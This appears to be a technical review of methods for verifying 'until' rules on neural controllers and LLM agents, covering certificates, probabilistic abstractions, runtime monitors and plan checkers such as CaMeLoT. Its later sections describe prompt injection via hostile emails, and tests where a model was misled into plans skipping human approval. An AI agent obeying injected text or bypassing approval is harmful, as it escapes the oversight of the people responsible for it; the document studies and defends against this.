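In the test case, a 12 kg spacecraft has to dock with a target while staying below a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. Networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning usually docked, but how often they obeyed the speed limit varied widely. In 4,000 simulated runs per network, one with two layers of 32 neurons obeyed it 5% of the time, and one with two layers of 64 obeyed it every time. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so unrolling the loop would mean analysing at least 50 copies of the controller.

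The basic method produced only one verified certificate, for the smallest of five starting areas, even with five attempts per area and 12 hours per attempt. Two changes made a large difference. The first was to fix V by hand in the goal and the forbidden region, so the network had to learn its values only for the states in between. This was enough to verify certificates for spacecraft that started up to 3 metres from the target in each direction.

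The second change was to divide the journey into stages. One controller brings the spacecraft to the target from nearby. The next is meant to bring it from further out to the area that the first certificate covers. With five stages, the proof extended to 11 metres in each direction, and the whole process took about 5.7 hours.

This is the most convincing example of an "until" rule proved without a time limit for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. All four tools in the 2026 competition failed on a similar docking task, even for only 40 seconds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the competition tools had to verify the controller they were given, while Mandal and colleagues retrain the controller along with the certificate whenever the solver finds a problem. Their proof therefore covers the final set of controllers but not the original one. The controllers are also small,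 with two layers of 20 neurons.

The proof guarantees that the spacecraft docks, but it may allow a very long time for docking. Mandal and colleagues set ε to one ten-millionth and β to 1, and V is −10 in the goal. If V never goes below −10 elsewhere, the proof allows up to 110 million steps before docking. In simulation, the networks took about 50. Nearly every engineer in command and control cares when B happens, and those who do should check the deadline that the rank implies or prove a bounded until instead.

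Rules with triggers and nested untils need more than one function of this kind. *Closure certificates* handle them with a function T(x, y) of two states, which must be at least 0 whenever the system can get from x to y in one or more steps. *Closure Certificates* (2023) introduced the idea. Two conditions are enough to ensure this:

- T(x, x′) ≥ 0 for every single step from x to x′.
- If x′ can follow x and T(x′, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

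For the handover drone, T(x, y) = y − x − 1 satisfies both, so every later position is at least 1 km further on than any earlier one. A drone that starts at 0 km or beyond can therefore send at most three reports from below 3 km, so it cannot stay in [0, 3). A similar argument can show that, under a triggered rule, every order is eventually closed.

According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), certificates defined on single states are inherently conservative for liveness and for general LTL rules, so they fail to prove some rules that hold. Using pairs of states instead doubles the number of inputs to the certificate function, from 6 to 12 for a drone with six state variables, which makes the function harder to train and to check.

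The closest work to the full problem is a 2025 workshop paper by Wang, Bai and colleagues, *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*. They use closure certificates to check neural controllers against any LTL rule, and against the slightly larger class of omega-regular rules, which covers everything a Büchi automaton can express. For noisy systems, they prove the rule holds with probability 1. They built a prototype and tried it on several common benchmarks. In principle, it can check "whenever ordered, hold until cleared" unchanged.

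Other researchers have extended the idea to systems without known equations. *Neural Closure Certificates* describes how to train a certificate from data alone, and *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses certificates to build a controller that obeys the rule. A certificate trained from data is only as reliable as the evidence that the data represent the real system, and learned dynamics have the same problem.

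The solver's check is the bottleneck for all these methods. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say that many earlier methods work only for systems or certificates with a particular structure, or become too slow as the number of variables grows. Their tutorial shows how to use a general-purpose neural network verifier for the check instead.

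If the rule needs only the weak until, there may be an easier way to prove it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse proofs from control theory that hold for unlimited time. Such a proof defines an envelope of permitted actions and shows that any controller is safe if it always chooses from the envelope. The verifier then has to check only that the network never picks an action outside the envelope, and it can do this by considering one decision at a time. For "hold until cleared", the envelope would contain only the actions that keep the drone at its post while the clearance bit is 0, and every action once the bit is 1.

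## Estimating the probability that the rule holds

For some systems, no controller can guarantee that every run obeys the rule. Engineers often model wind as Gaussian noise, which gives even extremely strong gusts a small probability. A strong enough gust can push any drone off its post, so a correct verifier reports a violation whether the controller is good or bad. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, call strict guarantees too restrictive for such systems and ask instead whether the probability of success exceeds a threshold. A probability is also the natural target when a learned model outputs a distribution over next states, or when a system is too large to analyse and engineers can only run it many times and count violations.

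### The recursion for an until

Let p(s) be the probability that a run starting in state s satisfies A U B. Then:

- p(s) = 1 if B is true in s.
- p(s) = 0 if neither A nor B is true in s.
- Otherwise, p(s) is the average of p over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

This is the expansion law with probabilities added. Suppose a drone must hold until another unit relieves it. Each minute it keeps holding with probability 0.90, the relief arrives with probability 0.08, and the drone drifts off its post with probability 0.02. While it waits,

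p = 0.90 × p + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 0,

so p = 0.08/0.10 = 0.80.

For a bounded until, the engineer starts with p = 1 where B is true and p = 0 everywhere else, then applies the recursion once per step. Here the probability after n minutes is 0.80 × (1 − 0.9^n).

| Minutes | Relieved in time | Broke the rule | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
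| 20 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With a ten-minute deadline, the rule therefore fails in 48% of runs, but in most of those the drone is still at its post and the relief is late. The commander needs both numbers because a late relief and a drifting drone require different fixes.

With no deadline, until and weak until both have probability 0.80, because the chance of waiting forever is zero. They differ when that chance is positive. For a state that always leads back to itself, the recursion reduces to p = p, which any probability satisfies. The probability of until is the smallest solution, 0, and the probability of weak until is the largest, 1.

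Triggered and sequenced rules require the product of the system model and an automaton for the rule, and the same recursion then runs on pairs of model and automaton states. A triggered rule can be broken at each order, so the risk grows with the number of orders. If the drone has an independent 0.80 chance of obeying each of ten orders, it obeys all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. With no limit on the number of orders, this probability falls to zero, so a useful estimate must specify the mission length.

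### Probabilities known only within limits

Nobody knows that the drone drifts off with a probability of exactly 0.02. Suppose the engineer can say only that this probability lies between 0.01 and 0.03, and that the relief takes the rest of the 0.10. If v is the probability of a violation in one minute, then

p = (0.10 − v)/0.10,

which gives 0.70 for v = 0.03 and 0.90 for v = 0.01. An uncertainty of two percentage points per minute has become twenty points for the whole wait, because the wait lasts ten minutes on average.

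An interval Markov decision process is a model of this kind, with finitely many states, a set of actions for each state, and lower and upper limits on each transition's probability. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that an ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which each interval is a single value.

To get a guaranteed probability, the solver assumes the worst permitted probabilities at every step. These are easy to compute. The solver first assigns each next state its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability to the worst states, up to their upper limits. In the example, the lower limits are 0.90 for waiting, 0.07 for relief and 0.01 for a violation, so the remaining 0.02 goes to the violation.

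This model suits learned dynamics because it can represent two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer divides the drone's positions and speeds into cells and makes each cell a state. A drone at the near edge of a cell may have a 9% chance of reaching the goal at the next step, and one at the far edge only a 7% chance, so the engineer gives the cell an interval of 7% to 9%. If the learned dynamics may also be wrong, the engineer widens the interval.

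When an until rule has no deadline, its guaranteed probability can depend on whether an interval's lower limit is exactly 0. If the relief's lower limit were 0 and the probability of waiting could rise to make up the difference, the adversary could keep the relief away forever, and the guaranteed probability would be 0. For systems whose dynamics are linear apart from random disturbances, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) collects enough samples that every probability is either exactly 0 or bounded away from 0.

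### Neural dynamic models

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) builds such intervals from a neural network that predicts the next state, with Gaussian noise added. For each cell, the method bounds the network between two linear functions, which gives a box containing every possible prediction from that cell. The chance of landing in another cell is highest when the prediction is as close as possible to that other cell's centre and lowest when it is as far away as possible, so both limits can be calculated from a few points of the box. The method then splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty and repeats the calculation.

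They use LTL on finite traces and choose among several controllers to make the guaranteed probability as high as possible.

| Task | State variables | Cells at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car overtakes an obstacle | 3 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Visit two regions and avoid obstacles | 2 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Reach a region and avoid obstacles, with five hidden layers of 100 neurons | 5 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

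The logic includes "until", but the tasks use the stricter form of reach-avoid, "always avoid" combined with "eventually reach".

Adams and colleagues prove that their limits hold for the network model, but their proof does not cover the machine that the network models. The master's thesis *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024) says that researchers have largely neglected whether the limits also hold for that machine. Ten Voorde applied the method to a cart with a pendulum, compared the network's runs with those of the original system, and concluded that the guarantees were relevant to that system. However, the training data came from a simulation, so the comparison did not include a physical cart.

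### Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, so its predictions vary more where it has seen little data. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) run the until recursion backwards from the goal on such a model, using a lower bound on the probability in each cell. They tested the method on a simulated vehicle with four state variables that had 50 steps to get past obstacles.

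| Course | Controller | Success in simulation | Average guaranteed probability | Share of cells with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | learned | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| One obstacle | rebuilt for the guarantee | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Zigzag | learned | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Zigzag | rebuilt for the guarantee | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The averages include cells with no guarantee, which obscures a large difference between the courses. For the learned controller on the zigzag course, dividing the average of 0.189 by the fraction of cells that have a guarantee, 0.193, gives an average guarantee of about 0.98 in those cells. The same calculation gives only 0.33 for the course with one obstacle. A commander could use the zigzag result by launching from a cell that has a guarantee, but the guarantee on the one-obstacle course is weak almost everywhere.

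The guarantee also depends on how the engineers trained the Bayesian network. A faster training method raised the learned controller's average guarantee on the one-obstacle course from 0.21 to 0.40. Wicker and colleagues attribute the increase to the method's tendency to underestimate uncertainty, so the model's predictions became more confident without the vehicle becoming much safer.

The model also draws new weights at every step, which lets errors cancel. Suppose a drone's model may be wrong by 1 metre per step, to the left or to the right. If the direction is random at each step, the typical drift after 100 steps is 10 metres, but if the real drone always pulls the same way, the drift is 100 metres. A fixed flaw in the modelled dynamics makes errors add up in this second way, so the computed probability can be too high.

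Certification took six hours on 90 processor cores. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although an earlier paper by the same group, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), reports certifying controllers for problems with more than ten state variables.

A Gaussian process predicts one step with an error estimate, but the second prediction has to start from an uncertain state. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) says that exact analysis over several steps is intractable even for a fixed horizon, so it converts the one-step predictions into an interval model and checks rules on finite traces of that model.

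The method of Jackson and colleagues, which also builds an interval model, accepts rules with probabilities inside them. In their example, the system must, with probability at least 0.95, reach a target and until then stay in states that are either safe or have less than a 1% chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. Read literally, this allows the system to be in an unsafe state if it is very likely to be out of unsafe states at the next step. Adding "and not unsafe" to the A part would rule this out.

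### Intervals straight from data

Engineers can also skip the learned model. DARSY, a tool that Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) present in *DARSY*, needs only a simulator that can start from any state and a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast one step can separate two states. For each cell and action, it does the following:

1. Simulate one step from many points in the cell.
2. Draw a ball around each result, large enough to contain the result from any other point in the cell under the same noise.
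3. Count the balls that lie wholly inside each other cell, and those that touch it.
4. Turn the two counts into a lower and an upper limit on the probability.

The tool then combines the cells with an automaton for the rule and computes a controller with a guaranteed probability of satisfying the rule. It accepts co-safe rules, including "until". In the worked example, a pendulum must satisfy "(not unsafe) until goal", but the unsafe region is empty, so the rule reduces to "eventually goal".

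The result has a confidence level as well as a probability, because an unlucky set of samples could make some interval wrong. For all the intervals to be right, each must be almost certain to be right. The pendulum has 40,000 cells and three actions, so it needs at least 120,000 intervals. To keep the total chance of error below 1%, the upper limit on the probability of an event that never occurs in M samples must be about 17/M. With 10,000 samples per cell and action, or 1.2 billion in all, that limit is 0.17%. Allowing for such unseen events at each step would lower the guaranteed probability by about 1.7 percentage points for a drone that waits ten steps on average, and could reduce it to zero for one that waits a thousand.

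*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of intervals by estimating each state variable separately. Compared with a method without this step, its guaranteed probabilities were up to 25 percentage points higher and it used up to 23 times less memory. The largest example was a robot with four state variables. The method accepts triggered untils, but it requires the noise in different variables to be independent. This fails if, for example, the same gust pushes a drone both north and east, although a change of coordinates sometimes restores independence.

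### A certificate for a probability

A grid of cells is not the only way to bound the probability. The inductive sets and ranking functions that prove a rule for unlimited time have a probabilistic counterpart, a function v on states with three properties:

- v is at most 1 where B is true.
- v is at most 0 where the rule is broken.
- Everywhere else, v is no larger than its own expected value one step later.

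If no run can wait forever, the probability of A U B from the starting state is at least the value of v there. For the drone awaiting relief, v = 0.80 passes the check because 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.80. The check covers a single step, as it did for the earlier certificates.

Without the condition about waiting forever, v = 1 would pass the test in a state that always leads back to itself, although B never comes. Cao and colleagues compare this certificate with an older one that uses two functions, one to show that the system stays safe and one to show that it makes progress. The older certificate bounds the chance of ever leaving the safe set, even after reaching the goal. With Gaussian noise and a safe set of limited size, every run eventually leaves, so the older certificate can guarantee nothing, even if most runs reach the goal first. It works well when the run stops at the goal, as in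 docking, but the single function is better for an ordinary until.

### Counting test runs

If no model is good enough, the engineer can test the whole system. Suppose it completes 3,000 independent runs without a violation. If the true violation rate were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^3000. This equals 5% when r is about 0.1%, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n runs without a violation is about 3/n.

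| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Engineers can do the calculation without knowing anything about the network, but they can easily misuse it. One hundred segments of the same flight are not one hundred independent runs, because they share the same weather. Retraining and retesting a controller until it gets a clean record is also a misuse, because about one in twenty versions will pass even if every version has a violation rate of 0.1%.

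If a run ends while the drone is still waiting, it has neither satisfied nor broken an "until" rule with no deadline. In the relief example, 35% of ten-minute runs end this way, and counting them as successes raises the success rate from 52% to 87%. The tester should set a deadline or report these runs separately.

A triggered rule also holds in every run where its trigger never occurs. If only 30 of the 3,000 runs include a cancelled order, the other 2,970 provide no evidence about how the drone handles cancellations. The 30 relevant runs show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate after a cancellation is below about 10%.

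These figures apply only to the conditions the testers sampled. If jamming occurs in one mission in 10,000, a test of 3,000 typical missions has a 74% chance of missing it.

### Conformal prediction for signal temporal logic

Counting violations does not show how close each run came to breaking the rule. Conformal prediction, used earlier to bound the error of a learned dynamics model, can also bound the STL margin. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this while a run is in progress. The method requires a rule with time limits, so it can handle "A holds until B" only if the rule sets a deadline for B.

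1. Train a network to predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
2. Set aside runs that the network has not seen, say 199 of them.
3. For each, subtract the actual margin from the predicted one. A positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the scores. For 95% confidence, take the one at position 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190, counting from the smallest, and call it C.
5. On a new run, accept the prediction that the rule will hold only if the predicted margin is larger than C.

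If C is 1.2 metres, a run with a predicted margin of 2 metres passes, but one with a margin of 1 metre does not. The method works even if the network predicts badly, because C becomes large and few runs pass.

The reasoning depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new run and the 199 old ones is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest 190 with probability at least 95%. Lindemann and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all runs are independent draws from one distribution.

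The 95% is an average over all runs, so the chance that a run both passes the check and breaks the rule is at most 5%. If only one run in ten passes, up to half of the passing runs could still break the rule. An engineer who needs a guarantee for the runs that pass has to test those separately.

The rule for a simulated F-16 was to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the prediction error was within C on 96 of 100 test runs, and no run that passed the check broke the rule. A simulated car was tested with two neural lane-keeping controllers, using only 200 calibration runs for each. The error was within C on 95 of 100 runs for both controllers, but one run that passed the check went farther from the lane centre than the rule allowed. Neither experiment tested a rule containing "until".

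A variant of the method bounds the predicted state at every future step, then computes the worst margin those bounds allow. This shows which atom is at risk, so an operator could tell whether A is about to fail or B is just late. But the method must divide the 5% allowed chance of error among the steps, as with step-by-step bounds on learned dynamics, so the F-16's 200 steps need at least 3,999 calibration runs.

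When deployment differs from calibration, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the difference. If one mission in ten takes place under jamming that the calibration runs never included, the method still covers 95% of the other nine, so its overall guarantee falls to 85.5%. If every mission takes place under jamming, there is no guarantee. New calibration runs under jamming would restore it, provided the enemy keeps jamming the same way. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists such shifts, and the gap between simulation and reality, among its unsolved problems.

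### A triggered until on a black-box controller

*ROVER*, by Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), includes one of the few tests of trained controllers against a triggered until. In their procedure, a regulator who cannot see inside the controller writes STL rules, measures the margin on recorded runs and sends the results to the designer, who retrains the controller. They tried it on the racing game Mario Kart and on a small wheeled robot in simulation, with 100 runs each time.

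| Rule | Runs that obeyed it before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8% | 99% |
| Car: after a sharp turn begins, do not accelerate until it levels out | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

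The average gain in these figures is 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because a caption lists the gain for the rule on sharp turns as 53 points, while their table lists it as 27.

The third rule is the triggered until:

always (turn rate > 1 → ((not accelerating) U (turn rate < 0.04))).

The evidence that retraining helped with this rule is weak. The 13 violations in 100 runs before retraining are compatible with a true rate of 7% to 21%, and the 5 violations in 100 runs afterward with a rate of 2% to 11%. The remaining violations were also more severe on average, with a margin of −2.13 compared with −1.56 before. The regulators had given this rule low priority, and the designers did not change the training reward to address it.

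The printed formula also has a gap, because it only checks that the turn rate is below 0.04, and the turn rate is negative when the car turns right. A car that swings from a sharp left into a sharp right therefore counts as having levelled out and is allowed to accelerate. Using the absolute value of the turn rate, as the robot's rule does, would fix this.

All the racing runs used the same track and conditions, and differed only because the controller chooses its actions partly at random. Sakano and colleagues say that their method addresses neither coverage of other conditions nor rare events. On a real robot, the retrained controller took a smoother path than the original but turned more often than it had in simulation.

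### A probability or a proof

*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023), which covers how to sequence trained controllers, calls lower bounds on the probability of success impractical for safety-critical uses. Its method accepts a plan only if it succeeds with probability one. In the paper's example, a drone must deliver to one site before another and avoid three buildings until both deliveries are complete, which requires two "until" operators. The guarantee is possible because the paper assumes that disturbances such as wind never exceed a known limit. It also depends on reachable sets that a tool computes from simulated runs.

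The proof's guarantee depends on how likely the wind is to stay within the assumed limit. Suppose the proof covers gusts up to 5 m/s, and the chance of a stronger one in any given second is 1 in 100,000. A ten-hour mission has 36,000 seconds, so the chance of at least one such gust could be as high as 36%. The proof therefore guarantees only a 64% chance that the rule holds on a given mission. The drone may well survive most of the stronger gusts, but the proof doesn't cover them.

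A failed proof gives a commander even less information, because a verifier can return "unknown" or "violation found" both for a drone that fails every day and for one that fails once in a million missions. A probability lets the commander compare the two drones, or decide whether waiting ten more minutes is worth the risk. It also lets the commander estimate the number of violations across many missions. At a violation rate of 0.1%, a force that flies 5,000 missions should expect about five, which may be acceptable if the drone drifts off its post but not if it fires without permission.

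The main reason to prefer a proof to an estimate is that an enemy can trigger a rare failure on purpose. Suppose a drone mishandles an order only if its radio link drops in the same second, which happens in one test run in 10,000. Running 3,000 tests will probably miss the fault, but an enemy who finds it can jam the link at that moment on every mission. Trying to prove the rule for every possible timing of the jamming would have exposed the fault, however rare it was in testing.

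Engineers can combine probabilistic and worst-case analysis by assigning probabilities only to things that nobody controls. They keep the wind's distribution but give the enemy's actions no probabilities, and the recursion uses the most damaging action at every step. Suppose jamming raises the relief drone's chance of a violation from 0.01 to 0.03 a minute and lowers the chance of relief by the same amount. Tests without an enemy would then give a success rate of 0.90, but the guaranteed rate against an enemy who can jam at will is 0.70.

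## Watching the rule in operation, and checking language-model agents

A monitor is a small program that checks the rule while the drone is flying, whereas the methods described so far check it beforehand. At each step, the monitor reads the atoms and reports whether the rule is satisfied, broken or undecided. It needs no model of the network, the wind or the enemy, but it can use only what has happened up to that step.

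### Three verdicts

The verdict is "satisfied" if the rule holds however the run continues, and "broken" if it fails however the run continues. Otherwise it is "undecided". For "hold until cleared", the automaton described earlier already works as a monitor, with its states done, failed and waiting corresponding to satisfied, broken and undecided.

| Rule | Clearance arrives at step 2 | Drone leaves at step 2 without clearance | Drone holds and clearance never comes |
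|---|---|---|---|
| hold U cleared | Satisfied at step 2 | Broken at step 2 | Undecided for ever |
| hold U[0,3] cleared | Satisfied at step 2 | Broken at step 2 | Broken at step 3 |
| hold W cleared | Satisfied at step 2 | Broken at step 2 | Undecided for ever |
| always (ordered → (hold W cleared)), with an order at step 0 | Undecided | Broken at step 2 | Undecided for ever |

Without a deadline, the monitor can confirm that the clearance came and catch a drone that leaves early, but it can never report that the clearance will not come. With a deadline, it can report a violation once the time runs out. Under the weak until, the verdict stays undecided while the drone waits, but an endless wait obeys the rule, so the monitor misses no violation. The monitor can never give a final verdict of "satisfied" for the triggered rule, because another order can always arrive.

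Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, divide "undecided" in two, according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now. A run that stops while the drone is still waiting satisfies the weak until but breaks the ordinary one, so this division distinguishes them. Their tool, ContrAgent, supervises language-model agents, whose sessions end. Suppose an agent must confirm every refund to the customer. If a confirmation is missing when the session ends, ContrAgent prompts the agent for it and records a failure if none follows. If the rule instead requires the confirmation to be the very next action, ContrAgent can reject any other action at once. Neither measure helps when B depends on someone else, such as a commander who doesn't answer.

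### Falling back in time

A monitor that only reports violations does not return the drone to its post. Engineers can pair the monitor with a fallback, a simple controller they have verified by ordinary methods. The network flies the drone until the monitor raises an alarm, then the fallback takes over.

The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. In the earlier example, a drone must stay within 1 metre of its post and is moving outwards at 2 m/s. If switching controllers takes 0.1 seconds and the fallback brakes at 4 m/s², the drone travels 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.5 metres before it stops. The switch must therefore begin by the time the drone is 0.3 metres from the post. If the monitor raises the alarm only when "holding" becomes false, the drone stops 0.7 metres outside the limit.

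So the monitor needs a second, smaller boundary. Engineers compute the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the drone within 1 metre, and the alarm must sound before the drone can leave that set. This is an inductive set like the ones used for proofs without a time limit, but it is computed for the fallback, whose equations are simple. The calculation assumes the network may command anything until the fallback takes over, so nobody has to analyse the network.

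The fallback must also obey the rule. Many drones fly home when something goes wrong, which breaks "hold until cleared" if they haven't been cleared. Hovering keeps A true while the battery lasts, but it doesn't complete the delivery or ensure that B ever happens. The monitor also needs a reliable estimate of the drone's position. If it uses the same faulty perception network as the controller, it may not detect that the drone has left its holding position.

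Some monitors, like the one based on conformal prediction in the previous section, predict violations instead of computing a boundary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes another, ProbGuard, which learns a probabilistic model from past runs. In driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. That is plenty of time to brake, but it was the longest warning, and a fallback has to work even with the shortest.

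### Agents whose steps are tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, such as reading an email, issuing a refund or disconnecting a computer from the network. Its trace is the list of these calls, with their inputs and results. Reachable sets don't help verify such an agent, because a large language model has billions of parameters and reads text, whereas the controllers in the 2026 tool competition had at most a thousand neurons and read a few numbers. There is also no equation that predicts what the next email will say. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for information integrity, calls static verification of such a system as a whole impractical at present.

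Engineers can still check what the network produces. If the agent writes out a plan, a verifier can check it before the agent carries it out. If the agent decides as it goes along, a monitor can check each action as the agent proposes it. Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, checking happens before the run in 15, during it in 8 and afterwards in 6. These categories don't apply to the other 9.

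*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that language models become less accurate at judging temporal rules as the relevant events move further apart, and as the number of rules or atoms grows. These problems affect a second language model used as a checker, but not an automaton whose atoms are evaluated correctly.

### Checking the plan: CaMeLoT

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, September 2026) presents a plan checker that extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In CaMeL, one language model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a short Python program. A second model reads the emails and other untrusted text but cannot call tools. A hostile email can therefore change a value in the plan, but not its steps.

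CaMeLoT turns this program into a model as follows:

1. A parser splits the program into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. Each of these becomes one or more states. At a branch the model may go either way, and at a loop it may repeat or leave.
3. The tool labels the states with atoms, such as which tool the agent is calling, which tools it has already called, and whether an input comes from a trusted source.
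4. A model checker tests the rules. If one fails, it returns a run that breaks the rule, and the first language model uses this to repair the plan.

The model leaves out the conditions on branches and loops, so it includes runs that can't happen, and the checker may reject a safe plan. This is especially likely with "eventually" rules. If a loop in the model can always repeat, there is a run that never leaves it, and anything required after the loop never happens on that run. The checker can rule out such runs by assuming that loops end.

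The rules are written in a branching-time logic, which can say that something holds in every possible future or in at least one. "On all paths, A until B" means that every way of continuing the plan reaches B, with A true at every step before that. LTL could also express the seven rules below. It could not express another rule from Nikolaou and colleagues, that after the agent checks a bank account's transactions it must still be possible to change the password, because LTL cannot express that something remains possible. Their statement that LTL would have been enough for their examples is therefore wrong for that rule.

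The seven rules are for an agent that works as a junior security analyst. "Isolating" a host means cutting a computer off from the network.

| Rule | Unsafe plan used to test it |
|---|---|
| On all paths, no isolation until the agent has called the tool that confirms the host | Isolates first, confirms later |
| No isolating, blocking an address or disabling an account without an earlier request for human approval | Isolates without asking |
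| On all paths, the agent eventually isolates the host | Never isolates |
| Whenever the agent opens a ticket, it eventually resolves or escalates it | Leaves the ticket open |
| No isolation immediately after scanning attachments | Isolates straight after the scan |
| No isolation, escalation or approval request before a ticket exists | Acts before opening a ticket |
| No blocking of an address that came from untrusted text | Blocks such an address |

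The third rule is odd, because an analyst who correctly dismisses a false alarm breaks it.

For the main test, Nikolaou and colleagues hand-wrote one safe plan of eight tool calls and seven unsafe variants. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the last, as expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot express. The test shows that the formulas detect the violations they were written for, but it does not measure how often real plans break the rules or how many good plans the checker rejects. The safe plan also has no branches or loops, so it does not exercise the part of the model that is only approximate.

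In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four plans from requests meant to mislead it, one of which told it to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught all four bad plans. CaMeL and CaMeLoT also blocked many harmless tasks. On 97 office, travel and banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, with no attacker present and repair mostly switched off, they blocked the same 17, and their decisions differed on another 16.

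The approval rule has a more serious gap. Its atom records that the agent has *requested* approval. In the "safe" plan, the agent sends the request and isolates the host on the next line, without reading the reply. Unless the request tool stops the plan after a refusal, the host goes offline even if the response team says no. Requesting approval differs from receiving it in the same way that "seek" differs from "obtain" in the two versions of the Pentagon's directive. The record is also a single flag per tool, so a request about one computer covers the next one too.

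CaMeLoT can also take rules from the user's request. A language model fills in a fixed form, such as "b is forbidden until a occurs", and ordinary code converts the form into a formula. The completed forms listed exactly the right required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks. When models wrote formulas directly, 182 of 655 from GPT-4.1 nano were valid, compared with 493 of 494 from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the form matters less for better models.

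Checking a plan covers only the steps in it. CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box, so if a tool called "clean up" also isolates hosts, the checker will miss the isolation. The checker will also miss anything another agent does in the meantime. Many agents have no complete plan to check, because they choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Dantas and colleagues say most deployed agents work this way.

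Where a fixed workflow exists, checking it is quick and can expose rule violations. The survey describes AgentProof, which checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 55% failed a rule requiring a human gate.

### Checking an order before the team carries it out

In human-autonomy teaming, a person gives orders to a machine that has some freedom in how to carry them out. Choi and colleagues, whose system's translation errors came up earlier, use a language model to turn the order into an STL formula. A filter then computes whether the vehicle could obey each part of the formula from where it is. If every part passes, a conventional planner, not the language model, works out the route. If any part fails, the language model explains the problem to the operator.

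In Choi and colleagues' first scenario, a school bus had to reach three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but the only way to one stop led through a zone closed until 9:00. ChatGPT-4o called the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 called it challenging but possible. The filter rejected it. All three formulas correctly required the bus to avoid the closed zone, so the filter caught an impossible order, not a flaw in the translation as Choi and colleagues say. Catching impossible orders is at least as useful in a chain of command.

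In another test, they deliberately inserted a demand that a small drone be in two distant areas at once. The filter identified that demand. The language model then told the operator that the areas were too far apart and suggested visiting them separately, which is much more helpful than a bare refusal.

The filter's simpler, stricter formulas also speed up planning. For a 30-second drone mission, planning took 286 seconds with the original formula and 41 seconds with the simplified one. The drone then flew the route successfully. These demonstrations used a few maps, so they don't measure how often the filter catches bad orders.

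### Checking each action

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the language model is still writing it. A typical rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order, and requires the order to belong to that customer. A solver tests whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If not, the model has to write a different call. ContrAgent instead checks the complete call, blocks it if it breaks a rule, and reports the missing step to the agent.

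| System and test | Obeyed the rules, without → with | Completed the task, without → with | Time per task, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, seven customer-service domains | 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% | 1.96 s → about 2.1 s |
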